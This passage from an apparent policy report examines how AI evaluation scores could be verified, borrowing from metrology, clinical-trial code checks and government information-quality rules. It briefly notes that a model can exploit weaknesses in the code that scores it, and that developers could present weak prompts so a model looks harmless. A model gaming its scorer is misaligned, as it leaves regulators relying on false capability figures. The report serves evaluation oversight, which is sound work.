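Dividing by 2, one less than the number of observations, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1. But a program that keeps only ten significant digits stores both large numbers as 3.000001200 × 10^14, gets a difference of zero, and reports a standard deviation of 0. NIST's *Univariate Summary Statistics* recommends subtracting the mean from each observation first. The deviations are then −1, 0 and 1, so even a program with such limited precision gets the right answer. Both formulas are mathematically correct,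 so a reviewer who compared the code only with the mathematics could miss the problem.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that software is correct. NIST's *STRD Background Information* (2018) warns that a program may get every reference dataset right and still fail on the user's own data, or pass the difficult datasets and fail an easier one. A pass does show that the program can handle data that has caused other software to fail. A similar collection for AI scorers could start with answers that have exposed bugs before.

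### How TraCIM works

TraCIM, short for Traceability for Computationally-Intensive Metrology, is an online service for testing software in this way. The German national metrology institute, PTB, runs its own TraCIM server. One of its tests covers software that fits geometric shapes to measured points, for example to work out the radius of a machined cylinder.

In the procedure Härtig and colleagues describe, a manufacturer registers, pays for a test and receives a key. When its software submits the key, PTB's server sends 44 sets of points that represent lines, planes, circles, cylinders, cones and spheres. The software fits a shape to each set and returns the results, along with its name and version and the largest error the manufacturer considers acceptable.

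The server then compares each result with the reference value. The permitted difference accounts for the manufacturer's stated error and the small uncertainty in the reference value. PTB doesn't accept a stated error below 0.0001 mm for a position or radius, because a stricter limit could fail software that works properly. If every result is within its limit, PTB issues a certificate. Otherwise, the manufacturer gets a report identifying the dataset and the value that failed.

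None of this requires the manufacturer to show PTB its source code. A developer could likewise let an outside body test a private scorer without sharing its code. The outside body would send a few hundred model outputs whose correct marks it already knew, and the developer would return the scorer's marks. For a hacking task, the test inputs might have to include the final state of a simulated machine as well as the model's text.

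Härtig and colleagues explain two ways to produce reference pairs, and both would work for scorers. An institute can start with data and calculate the answer with trusted software. For AI, experts could mark real model outputs instead. The institute can also start with the answer and construct data to fit it. A test designer could take the answer 1/2 and write it in every form a model might use, including 0.5, 2/4 and 50%. Real outputs show whether a scorer handles typical cases, while constructed ones can cover formats that have not come up yet.

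The TraCIM method has weaknesses that would carry over to AI. PTB relies on the manufacturer to state which program and version produced the results. The 44 sets of points are also fixed, so a dishonest manufacturer could adjust its software to them after seeing them once. TraCIM's design allows a server to generate new data or draw sets at random from a database instead. An AI version would need something similar, for the same reason that benchmark authors keep questions secret.

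The institutes behind TraCIM also set quality rules for the tests. Each provider is liable for the correctness of its own tests, must verify its reference pairs, and must state the uncertainty of its reference results. Tests should reflect common practical situations. Before any of this, someone has to write a complete and unambiguous specification of the problem the software should solve. An AI evaluation protocol would need to be just as complete and unambiguous.

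PTB's *TraCIM* page reports that the institute launched an improved platform in 2024 and has begun work on tests for AI-based software in medicine and manufacturing. Those tests would check AI used to take measurements, so checking software that measures AI models would be a separate task, though it could use much of the same infrastructure.

### Laboratories that measure the same object

Reference data tests only the software. An organiser can test whole laboratories by sending them the same object, or portions of the same material, and comparing their results. According to NATA's summary of ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories must monitor their performance this way where possible and appropriate. ANSI's *Ensuring the Validity of Results in ISO/IEC 17025:2017* presents these comparisons alongside internal checks such as repeated tests and reference materials.

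If one laboratory's result differs from the others, its staff have reason to look for the cause, which could be the instrument, the method, the software or human error. Agreement between laboratories is reassuring only to the extent that they don't share components such as a scoring library.

AI evaluators can circulate either a model or its saved outputs. AI institutes have run joint tests on the same models, and these tests cover the whole process from prompt to score. But sound harnesses also produce different scores. Suppose the choice of harness gives each laboratory's score a standard uncertainty of 2.0 percentage points. The standard uncertainty of the difference between two laboratories is then √(2.0² + 2.0²), or about 2.8 points, and gaps of up to 5.5 points would not be unusual. A bug that lowered one laboratory's score by three points could easily go unnoticed.

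When every laboratory scores the same saved outputs, this variation disappears. But this doesn't test the rest of the harness, so the two kinds of comparison work best together.

NATA's list of internal checks also includes blind samples, which have known values that the people doing the test aren't told. An evaluator could mix outputs with known marks into an ordinary run. This would be most useful where a person or a second model does the marking, because either might be more careful during an announced test.

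### A score near the threshold

Measurement uncertainty matters most when a result is close to a limit. A laboratory that states whether an item meets a specification must use a documented decision rule for taking uncertainty into account. According to *7.8.6 Reporting Statements of Conformity*, the laboratory should consider the risks of accepting an item that fails the specification and of rejecting one that meets it. UKAS calls a decision "worthless" if nobody considered uncertainty at any stage, because the risk of error is then unknown.

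Under the simplest rules, an item passes if its measured value is within the limit. When the measured value is exactly at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is 50%. UKAS accepts such rules only if they also limit the measurement uncertainty. For example, a vehicle might pass if it weighs less than 2,200 kg on a scale with an uncertainty of no more than 100 kg. The alternative is a guard band, a margin by which the result must clear the limit.

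Take a new invented case, in which a developer must add safeguards unless it can show with 95% confidence that its model would solve fewer than 50% of a certain kind of task. The model solves 47% of a random sample of about 1,100 tasks, which gives a standard uncertainty from sampling of 1.5 percentage points. The evaluators also run the tasks with several other reasonable harnesses and estimate that the choice of harness adds a standard uncertainty of 2.0 points. If the two sources are independent, their squares add:

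√(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5 points

For a one-sided 95% margin, the evaluators multiply the standard uncertainty by 1.645 and add the result to the score.

| Uncertainty included | Margin | Upper limit | Has the developer shown that the model is below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 1.645 × 1.5 = 2.5 points | 49.5% | Yes |
| Sampling and harness | 1.645 × 2.5 = 4.1 points | 51.1% | No |

Both rows show the same model and score but different decisions. An accredited laboratory would have to use the second row, because ISO/IEC 17025 requires it to account for every significant source of uncertainty. NATA explains that if the laboratory can't rigorously calculate the uncertainty from one of these sources, it must estimate that uncertainty from theory or practical experience.

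The developer could still clear the threshold with the same score if it reduced the uncertainty from the harness. If that uncertainty were 1.0 point, the combined uncertainty would be 1.8 points and the upper limit would fall just below 50%. A protocol that left fewer settings open could help reduce it. Developers would therefore have their own reason to improve and check their evaluation code.

However, the 2.0 points describe differences between sound harnesses and don't account for undiscovered bugs. A known-answer test can bound the error from one type of bug, the rejection of correct answers. If a scorer accepts all 299 correct answers in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it rejects no more than 1% of such answers. For a model that scores 47%, a 1% rejection rate would lower the score by less than half a point. The bound holds only if the test answers are realistic, and it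 doesn't cover faults elsewhere in the harness.

A guard band also changes the earlier case of the 200 hacking tasks, where the scorer missed two solved tasks and reported 99 instead of 101. With only 200 tasks, sampling error alone would require a margin of almost six percentage points, so the developer could show that its model was below 50% only if the model solved 88 tasks or fewer. Both 99 and 101 are well above that limit, so the bug would not change the result. Two missed tasks could still change the result for a model near the limit, but such a model probably is below 50%, so the mistake would be less dangerous.

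A decision rule can also have more than two outcomes, such as the "Retest" in one of UKAS's examples. With a combined uncertainty of 2.5 points, a regulator could clear models that score below 45.9%, require safeguards for those above 54.1%, and ask for better evidence on those in between. Metrology doesn't determine this choice. Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules* notes that no single rule suits every case, and BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. Someone has to decide whether the developer or the public bears the risk when the evidence is unclear. The EU's Code of Practice leaves much of that decision to developers because it doesn't quantify its "negligible margin of error".

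### Measuring something that has no unit

The most obvious objection to comparing AI evaluation with metrology is that AI evaluation has no equivalent of the metre. The metre is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, and any well-equipped laboratory can reproduce it. "Cyber capability" has no unit and no reference standard. A model may score 47% on one hacking benchmark and 80% on another without either score being wrong, and no chain of comparisons links these scores to a shared reference.

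Metrologists also deal with properties of this kind. UKAS discusses "qualitative" tests, which assign a colour, an odour or a place on a hardness scale like Rockwell C, for example. A Rockwell C test measures how far a diamond cone sinks into metal under a set load. The test procedure defines this kind of hardness, but a laboratory can still check the cone and the load. Similarly, a benchmark's protocol defines what a score of 47% means, and evaluators can check whether the code followed the protocol.

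UKAS gives an illustrative rule for a test in which a person classifies an odour. The laboratory may report the result only if it prepared the sample by the prescribed method, kept it between 18 °C and 22 °C for about 20 minutes, and used an examiner who had shown 99.5% reliability in a daily proficiency test. Evaluators could set a similar rule for an AI model that grades answers. To show 99.5% reliability with 95% confidence, the model would have to grade 598 answers whose correct marks are known without a mistake. A model can do this quickly, though classifying that many odours would take a person a long time.

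The lack of a reference standard is therefore mainly a problem for validation, because the scorer can still be tested against known answers. Such tests are less certain for free-text answers, where experts may disagree about the right mark. The reference marks then have their own uncertainty, which their supplier would have to state under rules like TraCIM's.

Evaluation code is also harder to check than a scale, because a model can exploit weaknesses in the code that scores it. Legal metrology accounts for people tampering with instruments, but the goods on a scale can't exploit its weaknesses. A scorer's good record with older models is therefore less reassuring than a scale's past record.

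Evaluation code may also change too often for an examiner to approve one version for years of use, especially when the grader is a commercial model that its provider can update. WELMEC has begun to address a similar problem in measuring instruments. An advisory annex on "dynamic modules", which can include software that learns, proposes that each result that depended on one carry a notice. A score from an AI grader could carry a similar notice identifying the grader and its version, so that a regulator would know when the known-answer tests needed repeating.

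## How clinical trials check analysis code

A company that wants to sell a new medicine usually runs the clinical trials itself or pays a contractor to run them. Its statisticians write the programs that turn patient records into results, which the company sends to a regulator that took no part in the trials. A regulator that receives a score of 49.5% from an AI developer is in much the same position. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, and they treat choosing an analysis and checking its code as separate matters.

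Many clinical trial rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry agree on common guidelines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both publish these guidelines. In the guidelines, the "sponsor" is the company or institution responsible for a trial.

### The statistical analysis plan

In many trials, neither the patients nor the staff know who is getting the medicine and who is getting a placebo. Statisticians call this blinding, and "breaking the blind" means giving the analysts the list of who got what.

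Under the FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the sponsor should describe the main features of the analysis in the protocol before the trial begins, and give the technical details in a separate statistical analysis plan. Together, these documents specify which outcome matters most, which patients to count, which statistical model to use, and how to handle missing values and outliers. After the last observation on the last patient, the sponsor can still revise the plan during a "blind review" of the data, without knowing who got which treatment. The sponsor should finalize the plan before breaking the blind, and record the dates of both steps.

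Setting the analysis plan before seeing the results stops a sponsor from trying several analyses and reporting the most favorable one. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work in any one analysis. If a statistician tries 20 independent analyses, the chance that the drug appears to work in at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Analyses of the same patients overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. The plan also makes it harder to exclude patients because of their results. Sponsors can still explore their data, but only planned analyses count as confirmatory.

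A test of a single AI model has no treatment groups to hide, so the closest equivalent to breaking the blind is when the evaluators first see the score. They could still copy the blind review by running the model, counting the dropped connections and unfinished answers, and deciding how to treat them before running the scorer.

### A fixed plan can have a faulty program

A dated plan is evidence that the sponsor chose its analysis before seeing the results, but not that the program follows the plan. METR could have registered its time-horizon formula a year in advance, and its code could still have contained the extra penalty. Checking the program does not show when the plan was written, since a second programmer can confirm that the code matches the plan even if the plan's author wrote it after seeing which version gave the better answer.

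In another invented case, a model attempts 500 items. It gets 300 right and 160 wrong, and the other 40 attempts run out of time. The developer must add safeguards if the score reaches 62%.

| Rule for timeouts | Calculation | Score | Safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 300/500 | 60.0% | No |
| Exclude them | 300/460 | 65.2% | Yes |

Either rule can be reasonable. A timeout is a kind of failure if the item was too hard for the model to finish, but it is poor evidence about the model if the developer's servers were slow that day. Excluding the timeouts amounts to assuming that the model would have solved the same share of them as of the other items, or about 26 of the 40.

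Suppose the protocol, dated before the run, excludes timeouts. The developer sees a score of 65.2%, rewrites the protocol to count timeouts as failures, and reports 60.0%. Anyone who compares the report with the original protocol will notice the change, but a second programmer who receives only the rewritten protocol won't, because their program will also return 60.0%.

An honest developer's code might count timeouts as failures because of a default setting. The protocol would look fine, and the resulting score of 60.0% would be plausible. A second programmer working from the protocol and the saved outputs would get 65.2%, and the two programmers would have to find out why their scores differ.

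If the protocol doesn't mention timeouts, the developer doesn't violate it by choosing the convenient rule. Two programmers might handle timeouts differently, and the discrepancy would expose the gap in the protocol. But they might also choose the same rule, particularly if both are used to a library with the same default. The regulator would then receive two matching scores, with no sign that the programmers had made a choice.

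The FDA guideline offers no universal method for missing values, but it recommends using a sensible one, preferably chosen by the sponsor in advance, and checking how much the result depends on it. In this case, a quick check shows that the model would have scored 60% if it had failed all 40 unfinished items and 68% if it had solved them all. The threshold is between those figures, so the outcome depends on how the timeouts are scored, and the regulator can ask for another run with a longer time limit.

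Which rule is cautious depends on what the developer is trying to show. In a trial meant to show that a drug works better than a placebo, statisticians normally count every patient, including those who stopped taking the drug, which dilutes the apparent benefit and makes the claim harder to establish. In a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, the same dilution can hide a real difference, and E9 warns that counting everyone is generally not conservative there. Likewise, counting timeouts as failures is cautious when a developer wants to show that its model is capable, but incautious when it wants to show that the model is below a danger threshold.

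### What the guidelines require of the code

E9 covers software in one short paragraph. It states that the programs used to manage and analyse the data should be reliable and that documentation of appropriate testing should be available, whether the sponsor wrote the software or bought it. The FDA's *Statistical Software Clarifying Statement* (2015) confirms that the agency doesn't require any particular statistical package. The FDA does expect the sponsor to document which package it used, including the version and build.

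The EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the current guideline on running trials, is more specific. It has separate provisions for the computerised systems that collect and store the data and for the statistical programs that analyse it. Its principles and first annex have applied in the EU since July 2025, and a second annex follows in January 2027.

Sponsors should validate computerised systems, including any trial-specific settings or calculations, before using them, in proportion to the risk. For statistical programs, they should apply "appropriate and documented quality control". They should also define in advance whom to exclude, make every transformation of the data traceable, and keep records of their checks. Each output should be traceable to the program that produced it, dated and time-stamped, and protected against changes. After unblinding, sponsors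 should depart from the planned analysis only in exceptional circumstances and should report any departure.

An AI harness resembles a computerised system because developers use it repeatedly, while a script that calculates one headline figure resembles a statistical program. The difference affects how much checking is enough. In *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization*, a review of quality control for trial programs, Finnemeyer and Phares explain that companies usually write or adapt analysis programs for a single study. The checks are meant to confirm that the results are right for that study's data, not that the program would work on other data. That standard would be too low for a scorer that will also be used to score next year's models.

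The EMA text of E6(R3) also states that the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data that trial staff enter, because it could then change the data without detection. AI regulators have barely addressed this problem. An AI developer that tests its own model usually holds the only copy of the logs, so a reanalysis could confirm the developer's arithmetic without showing that the logs were complete.

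None of these provisions requires an outsider to check the analysis code. The sponsor is responsible for quality control and can assign it to its own staff. Under E9, many trials, especially those of major importance to public health, also have an independent committee that reviews interim results on the treatment's effects and recommends whether to continue. E9 doesn't make this committee responsible for testing the code.

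The FDA publishes E9 as guidance, which does not bind the agency or the public. Sponsors can take another approach if it satisfies the applicable statutes and regulations, but because they need the FDA's approval, they have an obvious reason to follow its advice.

### Double programming is a custom

Trial statisticians call reimplementation "double programming". It is very common in the drug industry but isn't legally required. Finnemeyer and Phares describe a review of guidelines from ICH and from American, European, British and Japanese regulators, which found that most of the guidelines set principles without prescribing a method.

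The British regulator, the MHRA, comes closest to naming a method. Gamble, Lewis and colleagues (2024) report in *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming for clinical trials* that the MHRA's 2012 guide lists double programming among six acceptable approaches. The others include checking the output against the raw data while reviewing the code, reusing validated code, and inspecting the statistical software's logs.

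Double programming is still a strong custom, partly because it leaves evidence that is easy to show an inspector. In a survey of programmers at drug companies and their contractors, Finnemeyer and Phares's working group found that companies consistently used their most thorough form of quality control for standard datasets. For tables and figures, checks ranged from a simple review to writing three independent versions of the program.

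Academic researchers have less money than drug companies. Gamble and colleagues surveyed the UK's 48 registered clinical trials units and received 31 replies. Nearly all those units routinely validated the programs for their final analyses, but only 57% did so for interim ones. The most common method was double programming, which 24 units used, mostly for a trial's main outcome. Ten units used code review. In two, another statistician only reran the existing code.

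Only three of the 24 units used a formal risk assessment to decide where to apply double programming. Gamble and colleagues therefore developed a framework that bases the choice of check on how much damage a mistake could do. They refined it in two workshops, and an inspector from the MHRA attended the second.

| Type of program | Impact of a mistake | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning patients to treatments at random | Catastrophic | Always validate, with more work for complex methods |
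| Exploring the data informally | Minor | None |
| Searching for errors in the data | Moderate | Plant errors and see whether the program finds them |
| Deciding whom to count and calculating outcomes | Major | Double programming if complex, otherwise code review and comparison with the raw data |
| Reports that monitor the trial | Major | Double programming for safety and key decisions, lighter checks or none elsewhere |
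| Interim and final analysis | Major or catastrophic | Double programming for the main outcome, safety and complex secondary outcomes |

Experienced staff set the ratings using their judgement, not data on which checks catch which errors, but their allocation of effort is sensible. The decision about the 40 timeouts would belong in the fourth row, with the programs that determine who is counted. It takes only a line or two of code, so a reviewer could check it against the raw outputs without writing a second program. A regulator that required double programming for every script would be stricter than this framework and would spend much of the money on code that could do little harm.

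### How well double programming works

There is little evidence on how many errors double programming finds. Zheng found no earlier research on its reliability, so he or she built a theoretical model in *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation for Analysis Results*. The model represents a program as a long series of small steps. In this model, if only one programmer makes a mistake in a step, the two outputs differ and the programmers find the error. If both make a mistake in the same step, Zheng assumes that they get the same wrong output and miss it.

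If each programmer gets 1% of the steps wrong, independently of the other, exactly one will be wrong in 1.98% of steps and both will be wrong in 0.01%. Double programming would miss only about one in 200 of the steps that contain an error.

This low figure assumes that the two programmers make errors independently. Zheng writes that most undetected errors in practice come from algorithms and rules for handling data, which both programmers take from the same documents. If the plan were unclear in another 0.2% of steps and both programmers misread it in the same way, they would miss errors in 0.21% of steps, about 21 times as many as before. Zheng tested the formulas on simulated programmers, so the model helps explain how the method could fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

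Practitioners describe the same weakness. Randall and Coar (2020), in *Assessing Performance of Risk-based Testing*, call full independent reproduction the gold standard but write that mistakes still happen. They warn that a very detailed specification can make this worse, because both programmers follow it without asking whether it makes sense. Finnemeyer and Phares add that the second programmer usually sees the first one's results and occasionally the code. At worst, that programmer keeps adjusting the new program until it reproduces the original results, including any mistakes.

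Randall and Coar urge teams to record each error, who found it and by what method. Those records would show how well double programming detects errors, but the paper doesn't report any. The popularity of double programming is only weak evidence that it works, since Finnemeyer and Phares attribute its wide use partly to risk aversion. A lawmaker who wanted to require double programming for AI evaluations couldn't cite a measured detection rate from clinical trials.

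*When randomisation goes horribly wrong* (2025) describes several programming errors in the software that assigns trial patients to treatments. In the TANDEM trial, the program assigned 70 patients in a ratio of 5:1 instead of the planned 1.25:1. In another trial, REMAP-CAP, an error labelled 28 patients as belonging to the opposite group. Two analysts who started from those labels could have reached the same wrong result. Similarly, a second programmer who starts from the scorer's marks in an AI evaluation can check the percentage calculated from them, but not whether the scorer marked the answers correctly.

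### Regulators that redo the analysis

The FDA receives data on individual patients with applications for new medicines, and its statisticians often run their own analyses instead of relying on the sponsor's tables. The FDA's nonbinding *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025) describes how sponsors should prepare the data. The agency also asks for the programs behind the analysis datasets and the main results on effectiveness, so that reviewers can see how the sponsor calculated them. Reanalysis by the FDA is a more demanding check than any the guidelines require of sponsors, because the person who redoes the analysis works for the agency that decides on the application.

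The EMA has traditionally relied on the sponsor's analyses. According to the trade article *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*, the agency's assessors worked mainly from summaries and study reports, whose format didn't directly allow further analysis. European regulators could request the underlying data, but sponsors didn't have to include it with every application.

In September 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which selected companies could submit raw data, which EMA (2022) defines as individual patient records in a structured form ready for reanalysis. The EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) reports that the pilot included ten procedures and that its early lessons matched the expected benefits, which were a better understanding of the results, fewer questions for applicants and better use of inspections. The EMA has since called the pilot successful.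 A proposed reform of EU law would make such submissions routine for new medicines, but in June 2025 the agency estimated that the law would not take effect before 2028.

The EMA, a major regulator, approved medicines for many years without routine reanalysis, which is a fair argument against treating reanalysis as indispensable. But the agency had other protections, because sponsors had fixed their plans in advance and documented their quality control, and inspectors could examine the work. Gamble and colleagues note that a trials unit may have to reconstruct a published result from the raw data during an inspection. The pilot doesn't settle whether reanalysis is indispensable, because the EMA's list of benefits doesn't include a count of errors found.

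An AI regulator that relies on a developer's analysis has few of these protections. The EU's Code of Practice guarantees the AI Office only five random samples per evaluation. To check results as the FDA does, the office would need every saved output, the score each one received, and staff who could rescore them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A large trial can take years, so a few weeks of work by a second programmer add little to the cost or the delay. AI developers release new models every few months and may have only days to test the final version. Evaluators also have to adapt to each model, because a prompt that worked well for the last one may fail to elicit much of what the new one can do. A plan that fixed the prompt in advance would prevent them from correcting the low score.

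The FDA guideline partly addresses the problem of adapting by separating confirmatory trials, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory trials, whose design can change as results come in. Exploratory trials can't formally prove that a drug works, but they add to the evidence. A single trial can include both kinds of analysis if the protocol keeps them separate. AI evaluators can make the same separation by adjusting prompts on some benchmark items and reserving the rest for the final run.

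Keeping back only some of the items for the final run makes the result less precise. With 500 items and a score near 60%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 percentage points either way. If the evaluators keep back only a quarter of the items, it extends about 8.6 points. A developer whose model scores near a threshold may then be unable to show which side the model is on.

Incentives also differ. A drug sponsor wants to find an effect, and trying many analyses makes a false positive more likely. A developer that tests for dangerous capabilities usually benefits from a low score, so the concern is that it will try too few prompts. Trying more tends to raise the score, and an error in that direction is safer. A developer could even prespecify a weak prompt, follow its plan exactly and report that the model is harmless. The plan should therefore set a minimum amount of effort and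 a stopping rule, but leave the wording of the prompts open. It should still specify how to handle timeouts, because developers can draw out a model's abilities without making that choice after seeing the score.

E9's guidance on side effects fits AI evaluation better than its guidance on whether a drug works. The range of possible side effects is very large and some can't be foreseen, so confirmatory trials rarely provide conclusive evidence about them. According to E9, missing a real harm is usually a greater concern than raising a false alarm. It recommends collecting safety data as comprehensively as possible and reporting every adverse event, whether or not the drug seems to have caused it. For AI evaluations, this would mean reporting both the score from the planned prompt and the highest score from any reasonable prompt, and explaining any large gap between them.

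These differences weaken the case for checking code much less than the case for copying the analysis plan in full, because a scorer that rejects correct answers is wrong whether the evaluation is exploratory or confirmatory. Checking may even bring more benefit for the same effort in AI. A trial's analysis program usually serves one study, whereas a developer can use a second version of a scorer on every later model, as long as someone updates it when the protocol or the form of the models' answers changes.

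## What governments require of the evidence they use

Metrologists and drug regulators wrote their rules for particular fields, but governments also have general rules on the evidence that officials publish or act on. Some of these could cover an AI test score. The American rules are mainly about transparency, the British ones about quality control inside government, and the European ones about a company's right to answer the evidence against it.

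### The Information Quality Act

The main American rule is the Information Quality Act, a short passage in a spending law that Congress passed in 2000. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Background on Data Quality Guidelines*, a member of the House added it at the last moment, without hearings or a floor debate. The Act contains so little detail that much depends on guidelines from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office (Congressional Research Service, 2004). The Act binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't cover officials who receive developers' reports under California, New York or Illinois law.

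OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) require agencies to review information before they release it to the public. Information that has a "clear and substantial impact" on important public policies or private-sector decisions is considered "influential" and must meet a stricter standard. The agency must be open enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to reproduce the result.

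*Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (Vought, 2019), a memo from OMB's acting director, defines information as "influential" if it is a principal basis for a federal decision, so that officials would find it hard to reach the same decision without it. A score of 49.5% would be influential if a federal rule required stronger security at 50%. It might not be if officials also had trials with human participants that supported the same decision, however important the decision was.

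The memo also tells agencies to publish any specialised computer code behind an analysis, where law and policy allow. The disclosure rule seems practical for at least some AI evaluations, since METR already publishes its analysis code and data, although a critic told Government Executive (2019) that it was "not a practical standard in any field of science".

### Reproducible results can still be wrong

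OMB defines a result as reproducible if an independent analysis of the same data with "identical methods" would give a similar answer. This is close to rerunning the same code. Anyone who reran METR's public code before March 2026 would have obtained the same time horizons, including the effect of the penalty, so the horizons would have met OMB's standard if METR had been a federal agency.

OMB asks only that a result be reproducible, so nobody has to actually rerun the analysis. It values reproducibility as a way to correct errors, but more as a way for outsiders to find out how much a result depends on the agency's choices. With the right data, for example, they could see how a score changes when timeouts count as failures.

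Agencies can withhold data and methods to protect privacy, trade secrets or intellectual property. They must then apply "especially rigorous robustness checks", document those checks, and still disclose which data sources, methods and assumptions they used. A robustness check tests whether a result changes under a different method, so it would not reveal a bug in code that every version shares. OMB also suggests, but does not require, letting a qualified person redo the analysis under the same confidentiality rules as the original analysts, as happened with two large studies of air pollution and mortality. This approach would suit a secret hacking benchmark well.

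OMB (2005) separately requires qualified specialists to peer review important scientific information before the government releases it, and gives agencies broad discretion over how to run the review. Vought's memo says reviewers should consider the objectivity of the underlying data and how sensitive the conclusions are to assumptions. They could do both without examining the code. Information that has passed formal, independent, external peer review is also presumed objective until a challenger shows otherwise, so a review that missed a scoring bug could make the wrong score harder to contest.

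President Trump's Executive Order 14303 of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), strengthens the duty to publish by requiring agencies to release the models and analyses behind influential scientific information, including the models' source code "as applicable". The order concerns scientific models, such as a forecast of a fish population, and it is unclear whether a program that marks an AI system's answers would count as one. It also covers only what the agency already holds, with exceptions for national security, confidential business information and the risk models that guide enforcement.

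The order also requires officials who use scientific information in a decision to document its uncertainties, including how those uncertainties carry through any model in the analysis. This part could matter more for AI, because it applies even when an agency publishes nothing. An official who treated a score of 49.5% on 200 tasks as safely below 50% would struggle to comply. However, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

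### Which AI test results the American rules reach

CAISI is part of NIST, so NIST's information quality guidelines apply to it. In the July 2026 version, NIST states that it produces no influential scientific information and doesn't expect to, because it isn't a regulator. An archived copy shows that NIST already listed no forthcoming influential publications in 2013, long before CAISI existed. NIST's reasoning is weak for AI testing, because an agency can still base a decision principally on a report from another agency that has no regulatory powers.

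NIST also excludes from the guidelines reports it prepares for a single customer and research publications, including "code developed for research purposes". The guidelines therefore probably don't cover a private CAISI report to a developer. They cover a public report only if NIST treats it as official information and not as research.

If another agency later based a regulation on a CAISI report, it would have its own duty to check the report. OMB gives the example of five studies that nobody considered influential when they came out. Before an agency relies on them for a major regulation, it must evaluate whether their results are reproducible. Studies whose results are not reproducible must be sufficiently transparent and, where applicable, have documented robustness checks.

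The same principle covers developers' scores, because the guidelines apply to outside information that an agency uses to support a rule, a risk assessment or a policy. Vought lists industry data as an example. An agency that based a new rule on developers' scores would have to tell the public enough about the data and analysis to reproduce its conclusions, subject to trade secret protections. But OMB excludes findings in proceedings against specific parties, which have their own procedural safeguards. A formal ruling that one company's model needs stronger security would therefore fall outside the guidelines.

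The guidelines almost certainly don't cover the classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409 either, because they apply to information that an agency distributes to the public, and the NSA shares these assessments only with developers and researchers, "as appropriate". The gold standard order applies to national security functions only as far as the agency's head decides. Neither rule requires the NSA to let anyone else check its scorer.

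### A disputed benchmark number

People affected by wrong information can ask the agency to correct it. Agencies often took a year or more to answer, so Vought's memo set a limit of 120 days unless the requester agrees to wait longer. An AI developer may still release its next model before the reply arrives. At NIST, the requester has to prove the error. PEER, a group that files such requests, notes that courts don't review the outcome.

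In 2025 NIST handled a request about a benchmark number in its report on encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The report listed key generation with one of these methods, Classic McEliece, as taking 114,189 thousand processor cycles. Bernstein (2025), a member of the team that submitted Classic McEliece, argued that this was about four times too high. He said the number came from software written in 2019, not the version NIST was supposed to be assessing, and that anyone could check this by running the newer software.

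NIST (2025) refused the request 89 days later. It classed the report as research, which its guidelines don't cover, and added that the request would have failed anyway. NIST said it had copied the number accurately from a public source, was confident the source had measured the right version, and wouldn't have changed its conclusions if the number had been lower. It didn't say it had run the software. Bernstein appealed, and NIST upheld the refusal after a review by entirely different people.

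Bernstein had an interest in the lower number, and NIST may be right that it made no difference to the choice of method. But a number can be copied accurately and still be wrong, and the procedure didn't require a new measurement to settle the question. A developer that disputed a CAISI score could get the same response.

### How industry has used the Act

Companies soon saw the Act as a way to challenge regulators. *New Tool For Battling "Junk Science"*, a 2003 article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, presented it to chemical manufacturers as a weapon, but also questioned whether the threat of a correction request would change how agencies behave. The Washington Post reported in August 2004 that 39 correction requests in the first 20 months could have had broad effects on policy or the economy. Businesses, trade groups and their lobbyists had filed 32 of them.

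The best-known request concerned atrazine, a common weedkiller. In 2002 growers' groups and an industry-backed advocacy organisation objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) statement that atrazine affected frogs' hormones, arguing that no validated test for such effects existed. The next year the EPA allowed continued use of atrazine and said it couldn't yet regulate on the basis of hormonal effects because it had no accepted test for them. The request's influence on that decision is unclear.

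The atrazine argument and the case for verifying AI evaluations are based on the same principle, that a regulator shouldn't rely on a test until someone has shown that it works. Who benefits from this requirement depends on what the test found and who has to validate it. The EPA had to defend evidence of harm, so any delay helped the manufacturer. A developer that had to verify its own reassuring score before releasing a model would have a strong reason to finish quickly.

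The Act also has defenders. Bakst (2020), in *Strengthening the Information Quality Act to Improve Federally Disseminated Public Health Information*, values it as a way for the public to check the soundness of agency science. PEER, which usually files its complaints on behalf of federal scientists, argues that the complaints force an agency to confront objections from its own specialists and can lead to an independent review. PEER's complaints are good evidence that the Act isn't only a tool for regulated companies, though they don't show that those companies use it less.

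The U.S. House of Representatives has passed a bill, H.R. 6329, that would extend the Act. It would require agencies to base rules and guidance on the best reasonably available evidence that is "fit-for-purpose", at least where that evidence is influential.

### Checks on government models in the United Kingdom

The British government comes closer to asking for a check of the calculation itself, in guidance it issued after an expensive mistake. In October 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled its award of the West Coast rail franchise to FirstGroup. Officials had made errors in allowing for inflation and passenger numbers, and so had miscalculated how much money to ask bidders to guarantee. They found the errors while preparing to defend the award in court against Virgin, the losing bidder. The failure cost taxpayers about £50 million.

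The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how departments check the models (spreadsheets and programs) behind their decisions. The Treasury published the Macpherson review in 2013 and the Aqua Book, its guidance on producing reliable analysis, in 2015.

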